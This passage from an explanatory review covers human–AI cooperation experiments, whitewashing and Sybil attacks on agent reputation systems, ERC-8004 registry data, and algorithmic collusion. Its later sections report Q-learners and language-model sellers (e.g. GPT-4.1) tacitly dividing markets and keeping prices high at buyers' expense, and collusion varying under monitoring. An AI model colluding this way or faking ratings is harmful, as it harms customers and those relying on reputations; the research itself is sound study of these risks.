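*Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments, using several different games, in which participants trusted their AI partners but cooperated with them less than with people. This suggests that people cooperate less with machines because they feel freer to cheat them, rather than because they expect machines to cheat. However, Japanese participants in similar games have cooperated as much with machines as with people.

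*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment from Jaume I University in Spain in which participants played the prisoner's dilemma with an artificial agent. The agent acted on behalf of a person, so participants could not assume that cheating it would harm nobody. They played the game both once and repeatedly with a fixed end. The study also controlled for participants' beliefs and emotions, which helps to separate low expectations of a machine from a willingness to exploit it.

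Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied people who could not use AI themselves. Those who learned that other members of their group were allowed to consult it contributed less in a public goods game and made less effort in a weakest-link game, where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward. They also expected others to contribute less and felt more distant from them.

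The share of people willing to match others' contributions hardly changed, so participants seem to have remained willing to reciprocate but come to expect less of their group. This kind of decline might be easier to reverse than the one in Deroy's experiments, because people who expect too little could change their minds if the group cooperated. People who already expect a machine to cooperate need a different reason not to exploit it, such as the prospect of retaliation.

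Some studies suggest that retaliation also works on people in repeated play. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end against learning algorithms that either imitated people or maximised their own profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they played against the profit-maximising algorithms, perhaps because those algorithms' responses are easier to anticipate.

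Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let 126 people chat with GPT-5.2 while playing repeated games with it, and found high rates of cooperation. The comparison group, 108 people who played with each other, came from an earlier experiment, so differences between the groups may not be due to the AI.

How much people cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played with agents designed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as much as they did with other people, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise concludes that cooperation in groups of people and AI agents depends on how members behave and not on whether they are human.

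These findings may be compatible with Deroy's. In a single round, or near a known last one, a machine cannot leave its partner worse off for cheating, so the partner's attitude towards machines has more influence on whether the partner cooperates. In a longer relationship, a machine that reciprocates can give its partner a selfish reason to cooperate, even if the partner feels no obligation towards it.

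## Forged identities, false ratings and collusion

An agent's partner can retaliate or warn others only if it can recognise the agent when they meet again. People rarely change their names to escape a bad reputation, but the owner of a software agent can open a new account in seconds.

### Returning under a new name

Whitewashing means returning under a new name to escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else. In its model, players meet at random, see the full history of their partner's current name, and play a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are the trading payoffs minus 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

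If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. If names are free, a player can cheat, gain 1 and return as a newcomer. Established players therefore have to treat newcomers worse than they treat each other, which Friedman and Resnick call making them pay their dues. The newcomer delivers, and the established player sometimes cheats it. In a large population where mistakes are rare, this has to happen in a share

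1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]

of their encounters.

With α = 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average, and established players have to cheat newcomers 58% of the time. In units of the trading payoffs, a newcomer then averages 0.95 in its first round, while an established player averages 2.06. A player that cheats and then takes a new name has a 90% chance of still being in the game in the next round, so it expects to lose 0.9 × 1.11 = 1, which equals its gain from cheating.

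Most newcomers have done nothing wrong, but established players cheat them too because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. This lowers the total payoff, since the established player gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2. The average payoff falls from 2 to 1.95, or to 1.86 if a quarter of the players leave after each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members make mistakes. Players could spare newcomers by threatening to cheat everyone forever after a single defection, but then one accidental defection would end all cooperation.

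Real communities impose such dues on newcomers. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and traders of Magic game cards expected a partner without a reputation to send first.

An entry fee would serve the same purpose more openly, but it is hard to set when some players are much richer than others. Suppose money matters to a rich player only a hundredth as much as to a poor one. With α = 0.1, the fee has to be at least 111 to stop the rich player from cheating and then paying the fee again. A poor player gains at most 10 from taking part, so it would not join.

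Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that gives each person a single identifier per community. Cryptography prevents the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom, and players distrust anyone without such an identifier. This works for people, but to apply it to software, somebody must first decide what counts as one agent.

A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more to an agent that has one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this conflict in *Tempting the Agent*. Suppose an agent holds clients' money worth v and earns 5% of v per day. If it steals the money and then spends ten days without income rebuilding its business under a new name, it gains v and loses 0.5v in earnings. Cheating is profitable at any value of v, so a better reputation that attracts more money doesn't deter it.

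A deposit of 0.6v that the agent forfeits for misconduct would deter the agent, since its total loss would then be 1.1v. But honest agents would have to tie up that money too, and Gatta and colleagues point out that this can change how much effort they put into their work.

### One owner with many accounts

An owner can also run many accounts that praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. Simply counting ratings offers no protection against it. Under the Beta rule, an agent with one cooperation and nine defections has an estimated 17% chance of cooperating. Ninety fake reports of cooperation raise the estimate to 90%.

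A reputation formula can withstand Sybil attacks only if it treats some accounts as special. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can do this. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on which accounts they come from.

In a market where C has the best score and D has a poor one, D can create a copy of every account and have the copies rate each other exactly as the originals did. The copy of C then has the same position in its half of the network as C has in the other half, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. Because D owns the copy, D can trade under its name with that score.

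An asymmetric formula can start from accounts that the asking agent already trusts. Cheng and Friedman describe such formulas, based on paths and flows of trust. Suppose A trusts B up to 10, and B trusts D up to 4. Any trust that reaches D's fake accounts has to pass through D, so A gives none of them a score above 4, however many there are. But each could score 4, so A also has to lower the limit after a loss, or D could cheat A once with each account.

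Such scores are personal, so two buyers may see different scores for the same seller. An honest newcomer also scores zero if no one that A trusts has dealt with it, which is another form of dues.

Many systems instead weight each rating by the rater's standing, much as the PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the rank of the pages that link to them. A new account that nobody has rated then has little influence, but usually some. In the standard version of PageRank, where the average score is 1, an unrated account has a score of 0.15 and passes on 85% of it. A hundred fake accounts that all endorse D would therefore add almost 13 to its score.

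In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman adjusts PageRank to reduce this effect but says that full protection requires personal scores. Weighting also cannot stop a reputable agent from lying, since an agent that trades honestly may still rate dishonestly. The learner in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, for example, gave whatever ratings increased its income.

### What an agent's record refers to

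An agent's record might describe its operator, its model version, or a single running copy, whereas a person's record describes one person.

Copies of a model with the same instructions probably behave alike, so one copy's conduct is good evidence about the others. For the same reason, ten copies vouching for an agent provide little more evidence about it than one copy does.

An operator can change an agent's instructions overnight, and Huynh and colleagues found that rewording a game sometimes affected cooperation as much as switching models did. A new model version can also make an agent's record outdated. A forgetting factor would reduce the weight of the old evidence only gradually. If the record showed when the version or instructions changed, buyers could discount the earlier evidence at once.

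The model version and its instructions are the most useful things to record for predicting conduct, but the operator matters more for deterring misconduct. A running copy may exist for only one task, so damage to its reputation deters nobody unless the operator loses business too. A record therefore needs to name both the operator and the version to serve both purposes.

Proposals for agent identities disagree about whether an operator must be accountable for each agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes admitting an agent to a market only if its cryptographic identifier is tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create. Each agent would also post a bond, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent conduct.

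*The Agent Economy* (2026) instead envisages agents with their own wallets and identities independent of any human operator. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving each agent a decentralised identifier that the agent controls, and credentials that others can check. This cryptography makes it hard to steal an agent's identifier but doesn't stop the agent from acquiring another. If no person or company is responsible for an agent, its partners have to rely on dues and deposits.

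Tying agents to legal owners gives up the anonymity that Friedman and Resnick wanted to preserve. Their single identifiers might be a compromise if an owner could prove that all its agents belong to the same owner without revealing its identity.

### Agent registries in 2026

Some of this infrastructure already exists, mostly on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single operator controls. Gatta and colleagues trace its development. The payment protocol x402, launched in May 2025, lets agents pay for data and services over the web. ERC-8004, proposed in August 2025, adds registries of agents' identities, reputations and independent checks on their work. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator decides whether to release it.

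ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all ERC-8004 registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
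| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders, and on every chain at least 98.7% of ratings had no proof of a payment or a task. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

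Ratings can also be any number, and the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Even if all ratings had to be between 0 and 100, one perfect rating would be enough to raise the median agent's average to 90.

Xiong and colleagues flagged raters whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. Unrelated people who withdrew money from the same exchange could also fit this pattern, so the shares may be too high. But the largest groups also behaved like automated accounts, rating many agents in turn with the same scores and labels. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

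These results apply to the raw ratings. The designers of ERC-8004 expected others to build filters and scoring systems on top, and some have begun to. Little money was at stake, too. The median agent on Base with identifiable payments had received only $0.70, and the study does not show that anyone lost money because of a false rating.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting each rater's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. But a seller can fake transactions by paying itself through invented customers, losing only the fees. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a rating system based entirely on payments that agents have already settled, and claims that it makes such manipulation provably costly. The paper rejects paid evaluators for small purchases because their fees can be much larger than the purchase price.

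### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Even agents with honest records can cooperate in ways that harm others. Two sellers that reliably keep their prices high are trustworthy partners to each other, but their customers pay more as a result.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two Q-learners sold competing products. In each period, both chose one of 15 prices after seeing the two prices from the period before. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. The researchers measured the result by the profit gain,

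Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per seller, π_N the profit if both compete as they would in a single period, and π_M the profit if they act as a monopoly. For example, if competition earns each seller 20 and monopoly 30, a profit of 28.5 is a gain of 85%.

Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. The researchers then studied one combination in detail, with a gain of 85%, and forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices gradually and had usually returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. The price cut lost the first seller money in more than 95% of cases.

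The sellers never learned grim trigger, probably because one of them would eventually have set it off while experimenting. Their strategies look more like the temporary punishments in Green and Porter's cartel model.

However, high prices can also mean that the sellers haven't finished learning. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory or did not care about the future. Such sellers cannot keep prices high through the threat of later punishment. Economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain through rewards and punishments that make price cuts unprofitable.

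Calvano and colleagues have three replies. They took away the sellers' memory, and the profit gain fell to a modest level. They also made the sellers less patient, and at a discount factor of 0.35 the gain was only 16%. Up to 12 points of this could come from the fact that sellers had to choose from a fixed list of prices. (The gain rose slightly again at even lower discount factors, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

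They then checked whether either seller could have done better against the other's final strategy. In about half the sessions neither could, and across all sessions the average loss from imperfect choices was 0.2%. The profit gain in the sessions without such losses was about 85%, the same as overall, so the high prices did not depend on mistakes. The sellers also punished the forced price cut, which they would have had no reason to do if they had merely failed to learn.

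These replies are convincing about the sellers' final behaviour, except that the sellers rarely chose the best response in every situation that could arise. They are weaker evidence on whether real sellers would get that far. With settings in the middle of the range, learning took 850,000 periods on average. Sellers that changed prices once a minute would need about 590 days, although prices began to rise much earlier. Both sellers also used the same algorithm. In a separate article, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to assess.

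### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) put language models in the same kind of price competition for 300 rounds, rather than hundreds of thousands of periods. According to the summary in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), the models arrived at collusive prices without being told to collude and without any way to talk to each other.

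Lin and colleagues had sellers choose quantities instead of prices. The two sellers were copies of the same model. Each decided how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. Each seller could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, but they differed in which good was cheaper to make. They played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be, saw data from the previous 15 rounds, and kept notes for themselves. They had no communication channel.

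In a representative run, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the market completely, each selling only its cheaper good. The table uses the experiment's demand and costs to show why this is profitable. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay.

| What the sellers do | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sells only its cheaper good | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
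| Seller 1 also sells seller 2's good | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,500 |
| Both compete in both goods | 1,444 | 1,444 | 2,689 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying out of each other's market. Grim trigger can sustain the division if δ is at least 0.36, compared with 0.5 in the trade between A and B. Dividing the market earns the two sellers an extra 711 in total but leaves the buyers 889 worse off.

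In the GPT-4.1 run, the buyers' gain was about 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% that a perfect division of the market would produce. The agents still divided the market when their costs were 49 and 50, so they did not need a large cost advantage to do so.

Once an agent had left a market, it never returned, although returning would have raised its short-run profit. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents expected retaliation, but the agents may just have stuck to the plans in their notes. Calvano and colleagues forced an agent to cut its price and observed the response. Lin and colleagues did not run a similar test by forcing an agent to re-enter a market.

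Agents can collude without communicating, but communication can make collusion more likely. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets in which buyers and sellers continuously post offers and trade when their prices match. Sellers that could message each other tended to collude more. This tendency also differed between models and changed when an authority figure monitored the sellers or urged them to hurry.

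To measure collusion, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini read each seller's reasoning and actions and rate the evidence of coordination. They told the model to count even strategies that a seller only considered as evidence, so a high rating does not by itself show that buyers paid more.

### Telling collusion from useful cooperation

Collusion depends on much the same conditions as useful cooperation. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market needed memory, patience and a form of punishment that let them return to cooperation. Small, stable groups also helped. The profit gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When one seller entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60%, and cutting the price was often profitable.

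It is therefore hard to weaken collusion without also weakening useful cooperation. Hiding sellers' prices from each other may not solve this problem. Lin and colleagues cite work in which Q-learners colluded without seeing their rivals' prices. They also report that Q-learners in auctions colluded less when they could see past bids, so more information can either increase or reduce collusion.

A test based only on how the agents behave towards each other cannot distinguish collusion from honest cooperation. Forcing a price cut can distinguish collusion from incomplete learning, but two honest traders that follow tit-for-tat would also punish a defection and perhaps return to cooperation. The agents' own payoffs don't separate collusion from honest cooperation either. In the traveller's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two sellers get the highest cooperation score when both charge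 the maximum price, which would be collusion if the game included buyers.

Market shares can be misleading too. Many of the models Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers.

The buyers' gain comes closest to separating collusion from legitimate cooperation, because it measures the effect on people outside the agreement. In the trade between A and B, cooperation makes both better off and affects nobody else, while in the divided market the buyers lose more than the sellers gain. Researchers can calculate these effects in a simulation because they know the costs and the demand. In a real market, they would have to estimate what competition would have produced, and firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists developing reliable ways to distinguish the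 two as a research priority for the field.
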